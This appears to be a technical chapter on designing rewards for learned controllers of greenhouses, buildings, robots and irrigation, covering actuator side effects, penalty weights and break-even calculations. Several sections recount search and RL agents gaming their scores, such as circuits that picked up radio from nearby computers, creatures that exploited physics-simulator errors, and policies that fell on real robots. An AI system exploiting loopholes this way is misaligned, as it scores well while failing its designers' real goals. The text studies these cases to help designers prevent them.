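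A designer who spots the problem in a log might instead ban lamps at night, but the agent could still heat with them on a dark, cold afternoon. The ban would also block useful lighting, since growers often light their crops before dawn. If the extra light made the crop worth €1.80 more, the lamps' net cost would be €0.70, less than the boiler's. Even if used only for heat, the lamps would be cheaper than the boiler whenever electricity cost less than €0.089 per kWh, as it might on a windy night. An agent whose reward includes the cost of both fuels can take all of this into account. A ban makes more sense if the objection to night lighting isn't financial, for example if a local rule forbids it.

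### GreenLight-Gym's vents and screens

*GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024), an open-source greenhouse simulator for training controllers, does charge for lamp use. Its agents have six controls over a tomato crop. The table applies the inventory to these controls. The ranges and the last column come from the paper, and the uses, side effects and costs are general greenhouse knowledge.

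| Control and range | Intended use | Other effects | Cost to the grower | Direct charge in the economic reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, 0–130 W/m² | Warm the air | Lowers relative humidity | Fuel | Yes |
| CO₂, 0–5 mg/m² per second | Speed up growth | Escapes through open vents | Purchased gas | Yes |
| Lamps, 0–116 W/m² | Light the crop | Heat the air | Electricity | Yes |
| Roof vents, 0–1 | Release heat and moisture | Release CO₂ and paid-for heat | Lost heat and CO₂, wear | No |
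| Thermal screen, 0–1 | Hold heat in | Traps moisture, blocks daylight | Lost growth, wear | No |
| Blackout screen, 0–1 | Hold lamplight in | Traps heat and moisture, blocks daylight | Lost growth, wear | No |

The economic part of the reward at step $k$ is

$$r_k = c_{\text{frt}}\,\Delta y_k - \left(c_{\text{CO}_2} u_{\text{CO}_2} + c_{\text{boil}} u_{\text{boil}} + c_{\text{lamp}} u_{\text{lamp}}\right)$$

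where $\Delta y_k$ is the fruit growth during the step, each $u$ is the use of a resource, and each $c$ is a price. The program then subtracts penalties if the air leaves 15–34 °C, 300–1,600 ppm of CO₂ or 50–85% relative humidity. Van Laatum and colleagues left out the vents and screens on purpose, because the electricity that moves them costs almost nothing.

That is a fair description of the motors, and the reward penalizes much of the waste that vents can cause. If the agent opens them on a cold night and the boiler replaces the lost heat, the boiler's charge goes up. CO₂ that escapes costs money if the agent replaces it, and a screen that shades the crop reduces the fruit term.

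The indirect penalty has gaps, though. An agent could open the vents and let the greenhouse cool from 25 °C to 16 °C without any penalty for the lost heat, because both temperatures are inside the permitted band. If the crop suffered in a way the growth model leaves out, the reward would not reflect it. The simulator's 28 state variables describe the indoor climate and the crop, so they don't include wear on the vent motors. The simulator's built-in rule-based controller closes the blackout screen whenever the lamps are on in the dark, presumably to keep light away from the neighbours. A learning agent could open the screen then to release moisture, and the reward contains no penalty for the escaping light.

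These are inferences from the formula. Van Laatum and colleagues report total reward, profit and penalties, and describe no misuse of vents or screens. They report that the agents used the lamps very little, which they attribute to the high price of electricity. The reward prices lamp energy at 0.3 and boiler heat at 0.09, so heating with lamps would have cost more than heating with the boiler. Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, mention a "screen-use shortcut" as one possible explanation for a small gain in this simulator's reward, but do not report finding one.

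Real costs also depend on the site. The simulated greenhouse buys its energy and CO₂ at fixed prices, but many real greenhouses have a combined heat and power unit, which burns gas to make both electricity and heat. Running the lamps for an hour in those greenhouses may produce useful heat from the generator as well as from the lamps, and the cost entry for lamps would have to account for that heat.

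### Circuits that used the laboratory

Every unintended effect described so far came from a device on the list. Experiments in the 1990s that used evolutionary search to design electronics showed that a search can also find means that no equipment list would contain. In evolutionary search, a program scores a batch of candidate designs, then makes the next batch by recombining and randomly altering the best ones.

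Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. The search had ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in different ways. It had no capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing. A candidate scored

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

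where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ rewards a steady frequency, and $k$ is a constant. Below 60 cycles per second, only $a$ counted. The measurement covered 20 samples over two milliseconds.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but when Layzell put them on an oscilloscope, he saw a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. The circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a high score. Copper tracks on the board, connected to an open switch, served as an aerial. Holding a hand near many of these circuits raised their output voltage, which fits that explanation.

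The loophole came partly from the score. Rewarding only oscillation had failed in earlier trials because a random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore added a reward for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started, and an amplifier earned that part of the score as easily as an oscillator did. Designers of physical controllers often add similar terms to help early learning, so these terms need the same scrutiny as the rest of the reward.

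Other circuits in the same line of work depended on surrounding equipment that even a careful list of ten transistors and a switchboard would have left out. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current could leak to ground through it. Others stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. After two to three weeks and about 5,000 generations, the best circuit seemed to distinguish the tones perfectly, without a clock or any outside components. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones affected performance. The working part consisted of 32 cells, including some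 with no wired path to the output. Holding one of these constant badly damaged performance, even though its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit was less fragile than retellings often make it sound. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson reports that it worked over the whole 10 °C range it had experienced during evolution, and that at 43 °C or 23.5 °C the output was wrong a small fraction of the time. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect. Thompson counted the strange wiring as a success because he had set out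 to let evolution use the chip's physics freely, but an engineer who needed the circuit to work in many devices would not have.

### Free energy from faulty physics

A search can also exploit errors in a simulator. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of such cases. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that calculated motion in small time steps. The method was accurate enough for ordinary movement, but its errors grew when parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and used the accumulated error to move quickly through the water.

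In a later project with soft robots, the simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computing time. Evolution produced creatures with very few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The software pushed these cells back out with a force that moved the creatures along. The team stopped this by setting a larger minimum body size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the program chose the time step. Simulators of buildings also calculate in steps, and an agent that commands large, sudden changes may create the conditions in which they are least accurate.

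Robert Feldt's simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier had a different kind of bug. He wanted a controller that would brake the aircraft quickly but gently, so the score penalized high forces. Some controllers commanded a force so large that the number overflowed and was recorded as zero, which earned a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because he knew the problem was hard, yet near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the search algorithm, so he examined the physics.

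These stories cannot show how common such exploits are, because the editors chose the most striking from 90 submissions.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also favours whatever scores well, so it will probably exploit a simulator's errors. Robotics work from 2026 confirms that it does.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks that simulate a four-legged robot by predicting how it will move. The researchers rebuilt these simulators from 10,000 rows of recorded walking and trained policies inside them. The simulators were accurate on recordings that were not used to train them, and at most 0.2% of the 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. When the researchers tested the same policies under physics instead of the network's predictions, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

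The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Training then produced policies whose movements were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original researchers' policy. Years of building logs could have the same gap. If the old controller never let a pipe freeze, a simulator fitted to its records may predict that pipes don't freeze.

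*The Open Ant* (2026) also reports that, in early experiments with a walking robot, some behaviour earned a high reward in simulation but could not be reproduced by the physical robot. The researchers point out that learning directly on the hardware avoids this problem because the physics is real. It does not avoid the trouble Layzell had, because his circuits were physical from the start. It can also damage the robot, which in this case wore holes in its feet while learning.

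There is less evidence from working plants. Chervonyi and colleagues tested their agents on one control at a time, so the agents had little opportunity to use devices in unexpected combinations. The robot results are still a good reason to look for simulator exploits in chillers and greenhouses.

### Removing channels and narrowing ranges

The simplest remedy is to remove an input from the agent's control. GreenLight's greenhouse model accepts eight inputs, and the agents in GreenLight-Gym controlled only six. An agent without access to the lamps cannot use them to heat the greenhouse or to light the crop, so the designer has to weigh the risk of unintended use against the input's useful functions.

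Removing a channel can also fail if another device can do the same job. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled so that it could only push a small box. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open, and the arm then gripped the box. In another simulation, a bug had disabled an arm's main motor, but the arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round and letting momentum turn the whole body. After removing a channel, the designer should go through the pairs again and check which remaining devices could reproduce its effect.

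Narrowing the allowed range keeps a device available but rules out its extremes. Chervonyi and colleagues ended the episode if the agent ran 0 or 3 chillers, and they also limited the water temperature. The best policy then became running 1 or 2 chillers depending on the weather, but only one of their three algorithms learned it.

Narrow ranges also help with simulator errors, because the simulator needs to be accurate only for the actions the agent can take. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) trained a controller for a robotic fish in a crude simulation that had no wake and a poor model of the motor. The learned policy could change only a few parameters of the swimming stroke, and it worked on the real fish without further training. The researchers suspect that a freer policy would have exploited the missing physics, since "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". They did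 not test a freer policy on the fish, so the experiment shows that a restricted policy can work, but it does not show that the restriction was necessary.

For a building, this suggests recording both the range the old controller used and the range the hardware permits. If a supply-water setpoint stayed between 6 and 9 °C for ten years, nobody has checked the simulator at 14 °C. The designer can limit the agent to 6–9 °C at first and widen the range after testing the plant outside it, though this delays any savings available at 14 °C.

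### Better models of the actuators

Simulators often assume that a motor or valve does exactly what the agent commands, and some building simulators assume an idealised heat pump. Real devices respond late, stick or overshoot. *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform on which learned controllers compete physically against each other, replaced the ideal motor with a small neural network trained on the real one. The network predicts the motor's next velocity from the last ten steps of commands and velocities, so it captures delays without their being specified. Policies trained with this network worked on the hardware straight away, while policies trained with ideal motors failed.

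*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead adjusts the real motor's low-level controller until the motor behaves like the simulator's ideal one. Simple controllers in buildings already do something similar when they move a valve to hold a setpoint. The method can hide friction and delay, but it cannot make a boiler deliver more heat than its burner produces.

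A more accurate actuator model is not always better. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that a very faithful model can make learning harder. It also argues that measurements fitted to one simulator may not carry over to another, which ties a team to the software it started with. An actuator model also covers only the device itself, so even a perfect model of a vent motor would not show that the open vent lets in pollen.

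### Randomising the simulator

*Domain randomisation* means varying the simulator's parameters during training, so that the agent cannot rely on any one set of values. Van Laatum and colleagues draw each uncertain parameter as

$$\hat p = \mu(1+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal U(-\delta, \delta)$$

where $\mu$ is the standard value and $\epsilon$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a parameter varies by up to 10% either way.

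This can remove an exploit. Suppose, for example, that a trick earns 10 points when a certain parameter is within 1% of its standard value and loses 2 points otherwise, while the intended behavior always earns 3. In a simulator fixed at the standard value, the trick earns more. With $\delta = 0.1$, the parameter falls within 1% of the standard value a tenth of the time, so the trick earns $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ on average, less than the intended behavior. But a trick that works at every value of the parameter still earns 10, however wide the range.

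The method's main weakness is that it varies only what the simulator already contains. If the program has no variable for motor wear, no choice of $\delta$ will add one. In the *KlaskTron* experiments, the policies that failed with ideal motors had been trained with domain randomisation, and those that succeeded with the learned motor model had not. The result comes from one platform, but it suggests that random variation is a poor substitute for modelling a missing effect.

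The greenhouse experiments were also a limited test. Van Laatum and colleagues varied 28 crop parameters by up to 30%, and the agents beat the rule-based controller at every level. The parameters for the vents, screens and heating stayed fixed, so an agent could still have exploited errors in those. The program also drew new crop values at every time step. High and low values would tend to cancel out over a day, so the agents never had to manage a crop that grew slowly all season. Drawing the values once per episode would test that. Training and testing also used the same two months of weather from 2010.

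Testing on varied hardware can expose effects that nobody has modelled. To make his circuits more robust, Thompson planned to score each one on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's quirks would then score badly on the others. He warned that success was uncertain, because no set of test conditions could cover every combination. A company with ten similar greenhouses could do the same by trying a policy in several of them. If the policy does well in only one, the inventory for that greenhouse is probably missing something.

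## Writing the term for energy, water and other resources

Once the inventory shows which devices use power, fuel or water, the designer has to turn that use into a number, the *resource term*, that the agent receives at each step. The designer decides which quantity to penalize and how heavily, and a poor choice of either can make the controller perform badly.

### Five ways to charge for energy

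| Form | What it charges for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Metered energy or money | Everything behind the meter, including heat lost in motors | Wear, air quality, anything on another meter |
| Squared action size | Large efforts and, for torque, motor heating | Speed of movement, price of energy |
| Mechanical power (torque × speed) | Work done by the joints | Current drawn to hold a load still |
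| Energy per distance | Inefficient travel | Travel time, failed trips |
| Peak demand | The highest power in a billing period | Total energy used |

Metered energy, or its cost, comes closest to the owner's bill. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) presents a building simulator, sbsim, whose reward combines comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. The agent sets the hot-water and supply-air temperatures, partly because these affect how much gas and electricity the building uses. A plain sum of kilowatt-hours would treat gas and electricity as equal, even though they differ in price and emissions. The reward leaves out indoor air quality, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out. If an agent also controlled the fresh-air dampers, it could save energy on a cold day by closing them.

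Robotics researchers often penalise squared torque. This is a reasonable proxy for motor heating, because a motor's current is roughly proportional to its torque and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. The penalty also favours spreading torque across motors. One motor exerting 10 N·m incurs a penalty of 100 points, while two exerting 5 N·m each incur 50 in total.

The same formula fails when the action is a setpoint. In sbsim, the water temperature setpoint ranges from 37 to 82 °C, which the software rescales to between −1 and 1. A penalty on the squared action would be zero at the midpoint, about 59 °C, and equally high at 37 °C, which uses the least energy, and 82 °C, which uses the most. The agent would lose less reward by heating the water to 59 °C than by leaving it at 37 °C.

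Energy per distance is more useful for comparing finished runs than as a reward. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) compares climbing policies at a fixed number of steps climbed, because a robot that climbed less would otherwise look efficient. The ratio works poorly as a penalty at each time step. Suppose a robot uses 100 J to cover 1 m in one time step and 100 J to cover 0.1 m in the next. Overall it used 182 J per metre, but the average of the two ratios is 550 J per metre, and a time step without progress has no finite ratio. The designer can avoid this by penalizing energy use and rewarding progress in separate terms.

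Peak demand matters because many businesses pay a monthly charge based on their highest average power over any 15 minutes. A reward can include this charge by tracking the highest power so far:

$$c_t = p\,\max(0,\; P_t - M_{t-1})$$

Here $P_t$ is the average power in the current 15 minutes, $M_{t-1}$ is the highest such average earlier in the month, and $p$ is the price per kilowatt. If the month's first four averages are 60, 80, 70 and 100 kW, the agent pays for 60, 20, 0 and 20 kW, which add up to the peak of 100. The agent needs to observe $M$, because drawing 80 kW adds to the charge only if the month's peak so far is below 80 kW. The designer also has to reset $M$ only at the start of each month. If each training episode lasts one day and starts with $M$ at zero, the agent pays a month's demand charge every day.

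### Paying a robot to brake

A joint's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by its velocity, $P = \tau\dot q$. The power is positive when the motor drives the joint and negative when the motor resists the joint's movement, as a knee motor does while a robot lowers itself into a squat. If the reward subtracts this signed power, braking increases the reward.

Suppose a 20 kg robot lowers its body by 10 cm and rises again. Gravity does about 19.6 J of work on the way down, and the motors must do at least that much on the way up.

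| Charge | Lowering | Rising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed power | −19.6 J | 19.6 J | 0 J |
| Positive power only | 0 J | 19.6 J | 19.6 J |
| Absolute power | 19.6 J | 19.6 J | 39.2 J |

If the hardware recovers no energy, the battery supplies at least 19.6 J for each squat, yet the signed penalty for a squat is zero. The robot earns a net reward from this term if it ends an episode lower than it began, by walking downhill or crouching at the last moment. Discounting adds another small reward whenever it sinks first and rises later. Two joints can also push against each other, one producing 50 W and the other absorbing 50 W, without affecting the signed total.

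A charge that better matches the battery is

$$E_t = \Delta t \sum_j \left[\max(P_j,0) - \eta\,\max(-P_j,0) + k_j\tau_j^2\right]$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, $\eta$ is the fraction of braking energy that the hardware recovers, and $k_j\tau_j^2$ approximates the heat lost in motor $j$. With no recovery, $\eta = 0$ and braking earns nothing.

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalises positive power only. Its humanoid starts training under tilted gravity, which helps it forward as a downhill slope would. The robot has to absorb some of that energy to stay stable, and a penalty on absolute power would treat this as harshly as driving the joints. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots with arms to cope with faults, penalises the square of each leg joint's power instead. Braking is then penalised as heavily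 as driving, and 100 W is penalised four times as heavily as 50 W. A motionless joint incurs no power penalty, even if its motor is producing a large torque to hold a load, so the reward also includes a penalty on squared torque.

### Finding the break-even weight

The designer next has to decide how much the charge should count. With the scaling constants $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_T$ written out, the weighted sum of energy and comfort is

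$$r = -w\,\lambda_P P - (1-w)\,\lambda_T d$$

where $P$ is in watts and $d$ in degrees outside the comfort range. Suppose it takes $\Delta P$ more watts to bring the room one degree closer to the range. The extra power lowers the reward by $w\lambda_P\Delta P$, and the extra comfort raises it by $(1-w)\lambda_T$. These are equal at the break-even weight

$$w^* = \frac{\lambda_T}{\lambda_T + \lambda_P\,\Delta P}$$

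Below $w^*$, the agent gains by paying for comfort. Above it, the agent gains by saving power and letting the room drift.

For example, let $\lambda_P = 0.0001$ per watt and $\lambda_T = 1$ per degree, and compare a small, well-insulated building with a large, leaky one.

| | Small building | Large building |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed per degree | 500 W | 20,000 W |
| Break-even weight | 0.95 | 0.33 |
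| Energy penalty per degree at $w = 0.5$ | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| Comfort gain per degree at $w = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the agent does at $w = 0.5$ | Keeps the room comfortable | Lets the room drift |

The "balanced" weight of 0.5 therefore protects comfort in the first building and sacrifices it in the second.

The weight is easier to choose by starting from how much the owner would pay for comfort. With these constants and $w = 0.5$, the agent gains reward by using up to 10,000 W to remove one degree of discomfort. At €0.25 per kWh, that power costs €2.50 an hour. If the owner would pay only €0.75 an hour for the same degree, the limit should be 3,000 W, which gives $w = 1/(1 + 0.3) = 0.77$.

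The calculation assumes steady conditions, but the power needed per degree changes with the weather and the time of day, so an agent trained with a single weight can maintain comfort in May and sacrifice it in August. If every degree takes the same power, the agent's choice is also all or nothing, so a small change in $w$ near the break-even point reverses its behaviour, while a large change elsewhere may have no effect.

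### Comparing weights in simulated buildings

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* compares comfort weights of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in a simulated office and a simulated data centre. Comfort improved most as the weight rose from 25% to 50%, and less after that. Better comfort usually required more power, but in the office in a cool climate it required hardly any extra.

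In two cases, a comfort weight of 100% gave slightly worse comfort than 75%. The researchers also tried 95%, 97% and 99%, found similar results, and concluded that the agents had reached a physical limit. This fits the break-even calculation. Once the comfort gain outweighs the energy penalty, raising the comfort weight further cannot increase the equipment's capacity. At 100%, the reward contains no energy penalty, so it does not discourage waste.

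These percentages do not transfer directly to another building, because the researchers chose the scaling constants empirically. They also use $\omega$ for the weight on comfort in one formula and the weight on power in another, so a designer who copied a value of 0.75 without checking which formula it belonged to could reverse the intended priority.

Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, used a similar reward for simulated buildings in five cities. They trained agents with an energy weight of 0.1, which favoured comfort, then rescored the same policies at other weights and compared them with the simulator's default controller. In London and New York, the default controller scored higher than the agents once the weight passed about 0.5. The threshold was higher in Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore. Yu and colleagues did not retrain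 the agents at the other weights, so the results do not show how an agent trained at 0.5 would behave.

The default controller was also a weak comparison in Singapore. Its cooling setpoint was 380 K, or 107 °C, so it never switched on the air conditioning.

As printed, this study's discomfort formula adds the room's distance from 18 °C to its distance from 24 °C. The sum is 6 anywhere between those limits and rises by 2 for each degree outside them. The constant 6 does not affect which policy is best at a given weight, but the slope of 2 has the same effect as doubling $\lambda_T$ in a formula with a slope of 1.

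### Charges that are too small or too large

When the penalty for using a resource is too small, the agent uses the resource even when it helps only slightly. *ECO* (2026), a paper on energy use in humanoid walking, argues that energy penalties often do little to reduce excessive torque because researchers keep them small to avoid disturbing the main task.

A penalty on resource use can be very small compared with the reward for the task. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) trains several walking robots, and for one humanoid it gives squared knee torque a weight of 0.00000015, while following the commanded speed adds up to 1 to the reward. Even if each knee exerted 100 N·m, the penalty would be only 0.003. That can still affect which gait the robot learns when two follow the command equally well, but it won't make the robot give up any speed.

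A small weight can still produce a significant penalty. For the four-legged robots in the same work, the weight on squared torque is 0.0002, and perfect speed tracking earns 1.5 points. If each of a robot's 12 joints exerts 10 N·m, the penalty is $0.0002 \times 12 \times 10^2 = 0.24$, or 16% of the speed reward. To judge whether a weight is small, the designer has to calculate the penalty at typical torques.

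When the penalty is too large, the agent may get the most reward by doing nothing, like the simulated chiller agents that learned to run no chillers. *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (2025) warns that heavy energy weights can make a walking robot ignore speed commands or avoid moving. In the example above, multiplying the torque weight by ten would raise the penalty to 2.4, more than the reward the robot could get by walking. If standing took much less torque, the robot would score higher by standing still.

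Slow commands are likely to fail first. The speed reward in *Bridging the Gap* has the form

$$1.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-v)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where $c$ is the commanded speed and $v$ is the actual speed, both in metres per second. If the command is 1 m/s, standing still earns only 0.03, so walking correctly gains 1.47 points. If the command is 0.3 m/s, standing still already earns 1.05, and walking gains only 0.45. A torque penalty of 0.6 points more than standing would make the robot ignore the second command but obey the first.

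A robot may also stand still when walking would earn more reward. Early in training, its clumsy movements use energy, which the reward penalizes, without bringing it closer to the commanded speed. It may therefore learn to keep still before it discovers how to walk. To distinguish this from an energy penalty that is too large, the designer can score a working gait with the same reward. If the gait scores higher than standing still, the robot has got stuck during training.

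One remedy is to train the robot without the energy penalty first. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* did this, then fine-tuned five copies of the policy with energy weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. On 6 cm steps, the average energy to climb one step fell from 740 J to 505 J as the weight rose. Reliability fell mostly at the low weights, then stayed steady until the penalty became large. The paper selected a weight of 4, at which the robot used an average of 658 J to climb one step.

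On the real robot, that policy climbed two steps in 8 of 10 trials and used an average of 823 J in the successful climbs. A larger energy penalty might lower this average while causing more falls, so the designer has to compare success rates as well as energy use.

The energy term can also determine how the robot moves. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained four-legged robots to minimise mechanical energy and did not program a gait. On flat ground, the robots developed gaits like those of horses and sheep, and on rough ground they stepped irregularly, as animals do.

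### Effort terms in a simulated arm

The most detailed test of effort penalties used simulated human movement. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained 517 policies, most of them for an arm with 26 muscles. The tasks included pressing the correct one of four coloured buttons, pointing at a target and following a moving one. The reward combined a bonus for success with penalties for distance from the target and for effort.

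They compared four effort formulas. The simplest penalizes the squared size of the muscle commands, $c_1\lVert u\rVert^2$. Two others add a penalty for changes in torque or for joint acceleration, and the fourth combines penalties for muscle commands, jerky movement and mechanical work.

In the button task, the researchers varied the effort weight from 0.05 to 20 while keeping the distance weight at 1 and the success bonus at 8. Weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on the formula. At weights above 10, agents with any of the three more complex formulas could press only the nearest button or none. Changing the weight affected performance least with the simplest formula. However, each formula has its own internal coefficients, so a weight of 10 may penalize effort much more heavily in one than in another.

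The failures also differed. With a large penalty on torque changes, the arm did not move. When the formula included joint acceleration, the arm rose but stayed straight. With the squared muscle penalty, the arm bent and reached towards the buttons but stopped below them. If a trained robot fails in one of these ways, its posture may help the designer find the term that needs a smaller weight.

An effort weight below 0.2 could also be too low, leaving some agents with awkward movements, such as pressing a button with the back of the hand.

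Selder and colleagues recommend training without an effort term first and adding one only if the movement is unstable, such as when the hand trembles. If the arm then fails to approach the target, they advise lowering the effort weight or raising the distance weight. In a separate keyboard task, agents made errors in at most 10% of characters without an effort term and in fewer than 20% with the simplest effort term.

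This advice suits tasks where effort affects only the style of movement. But a building's energy bill is part of the owner's true objective, so the final reward has to include it. Leaving out the energy term at the start of training may still help an agent learn to control the building.

### An office that needed no extra heating

Before tuning an energy weight, the designer should check whether the agent faces a trade-off. Li and Zhang (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* for a two-storey California office simulated in sbsim. The agent set the supply-air and hot-water temperatures every five minutes. The reward weighted comfort at 0.2, and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.4 each.

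They compared the trained agent with the building's usual schedule and with a *minimum-action policy*, which involved no learning and held both temperatures at their lowest permitted values all day. The simulation covered one mild day in July 2023, with outdoor temperatures of 15–20 °C.

| Controller | Cost for the day | Comfort violations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual schedule | \$41.27 | 0% |
| Agent, training data pre-filled from the schedule | \$37.18 | 0% |
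| Agent, no pre-filled data | \$35.57 | 0% |
| Minimum-action policy | \$35.51 | 0% |

The standard agent cut the cost by 9.9% relative to the schedule, less than the 14% saved by choosing the lowest settings. Of the remaining \$35.51, electricity accounted for \$35.44. The fans and pumps ran continuously, and neither setpoint could switch them off. Lowering the minimum water temperature by another 10 °C saved only three cents.

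Most of the agent's remaining waste came from its training data. The learning algorithm, SAC, stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. In the standard set-up, this store begins with 1,440 steps, or five days, of the usual schedule, which heats the water to 77 °C during working hours. Li and Zhang argue that these examples biased the agent towards hot water. Starting with an empty store closed 96% of the gap between the agent and the minimum-action policy, leaving a difference of six cents. They attribute this difference to SAC's bonus for varying its actions, which makes it hard for the agent to hold a setting exactly at its limit.

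The minimum-action policy used less energy and emitted less carbon than the agent, and it kept the rooms just as comfortable. It would therefore have scored higher on the agent's reward, so the problem was poor learning rather than the reward.

Li and Zhang also found that sbsim supplied a discount factor of 0.9 at every step, which a designer who checked only the learning software's setting would have missed. The software multiplied this by its own factor, the common 0.99, to give 0.891. This shortened the agent's horizon from 8.3 hours to about nine steps, or 46 minutes, which is too short to plan for people arriving later in the day.

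Correcting the discount raised the daily cost only from \$37.18 to \$37.41. When Li and Zhang also doubled the comfort weight to 0.4, the agent began heating the building in advance and the cost rose to \$38.49. The longer horizon helped the agent pursue comfort, although the building was already comfortable.

Apart from that case, changing the weights barely mattered. Li and Zhang tried cutting the comfort weight to 0.05 and varying the weights with occupancy, and the seven alternative set-ups in their main comparison all cost between \$37.35 and \$37.42. Since the rooms stayed comfortable, the comfort penalty was zero and the reward reduced to

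$$r = -w_e C_{\text{energy}} - w_c C_{\text{carbon}}$$

Lower settings reduced both remaining penalties, so the same settings were best for any positive weights. The comfort penalty is also zero whenever the building is empty, whatever its temperature, so changing the comfort weight at night has no effect. The agents missed the best settings because they all started with the same pre-filled data.

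On a cold winter day, the minimum settings would probably leave the rooms uncomfortable, so the agent would have to trade energy use against comfort, and the break-even weight would matter again. It might also matter whether the reward penalizes energy cost or carbon emissions, because the building can heat its water with gas or its air with electricity. Li and Zhang expect the boiler to become necessary when the outdoor temperature is more than 15–20 °C below the setpoint, but they tested only the July day.

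### Charging for both too little and too much water

Some resources have a healthy range, and the reward has to account for both ends. Dry soil harms a tree, while waterlogged soil wastes water and deprives the roots of oxygen. Ding (2023), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, describes a controller for almond trees whose root zone should hold between 4.72 and 7.08 inches of water. Each night, the controller chose how much water to apply. Its penalty was

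$$
\text{penalty} =
\begin{cases}
3\,(V - V_{\text{high}}) + 8a & \text{if the soil is too wet}\\
3a & \text{if it is in the healthy range}\\
10\,(V_{\text{low}} - V) + a & \text{if it is too dry}
\end{cases}
$$

where $V$ is the soil's water content, $V_{\text{low}}$ and $V_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the healthy range, and $a$ is the water applied, all in inches.

Ding compared this with a simpler reward that used only the last line. The simpler reward does not penalize water use as long as the soil moisture stays above the lower limit. The agent therefore has no reason to flood the orchard or to stop watering, but extra water protects it from a later penalty for dryness. In a simulated season of 246 days, the agent trained with the full reward used 2.04% less water. The difference is small, and Ding did not compare the two rewards on real trees.

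The field trial compared a controller trained with the full reward against two existing methods. For 15 days, each method watered two of six young almond trees. The trained controller used 9.52% less water than a method that replaced the previous day's estimated losses, and 3.79% less than one that responded to soil sensors. The sensor-based method also let the soil become too dry on four days. With only two trees per method, differences between trees could have affected these figures. On two windy days, a safety check replaced the controller's choice with that of the loss-based method, so the savings are those of the controller and safety check together.

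The printed formula is flawed because the agent does better by keeping the tree slightly too dry. The penalty per inch of water triples when the soil enters the healthy range. Suppose the controller applies 0.3 inches every night. The penalty is $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ just inside the healthy range, but $10 \times 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.4$ if the soil is 0.01 inches too dry.

The safety check would block many such choices. In a simulated season without it, the soil was too dry on 21 days. Ding attributes this to weather that differed from the training data, but the incentive in the formula may have contributed. Giving water the same weight in all three cases would remove the incentive. With a weight of 3, the penalty would be 0.9 just inside the healthy range and 1.0 just below it.

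*NDRL* (Xu and He, 2025) varies the reward term for water use according to the crop's condition. Its agent controls water and nitrogen fertiliser for simulated cotton and earns its main reward from yield. The agent loses points for above-average watering when the crop shows no stress and gains points for it when the crop is short of water. A separate large penalty discourages it from using up the season's allowance. The bonus for watering a stressed crop could give the agent a reason to let stress develop first, although the lost yield would reduce its main reward.

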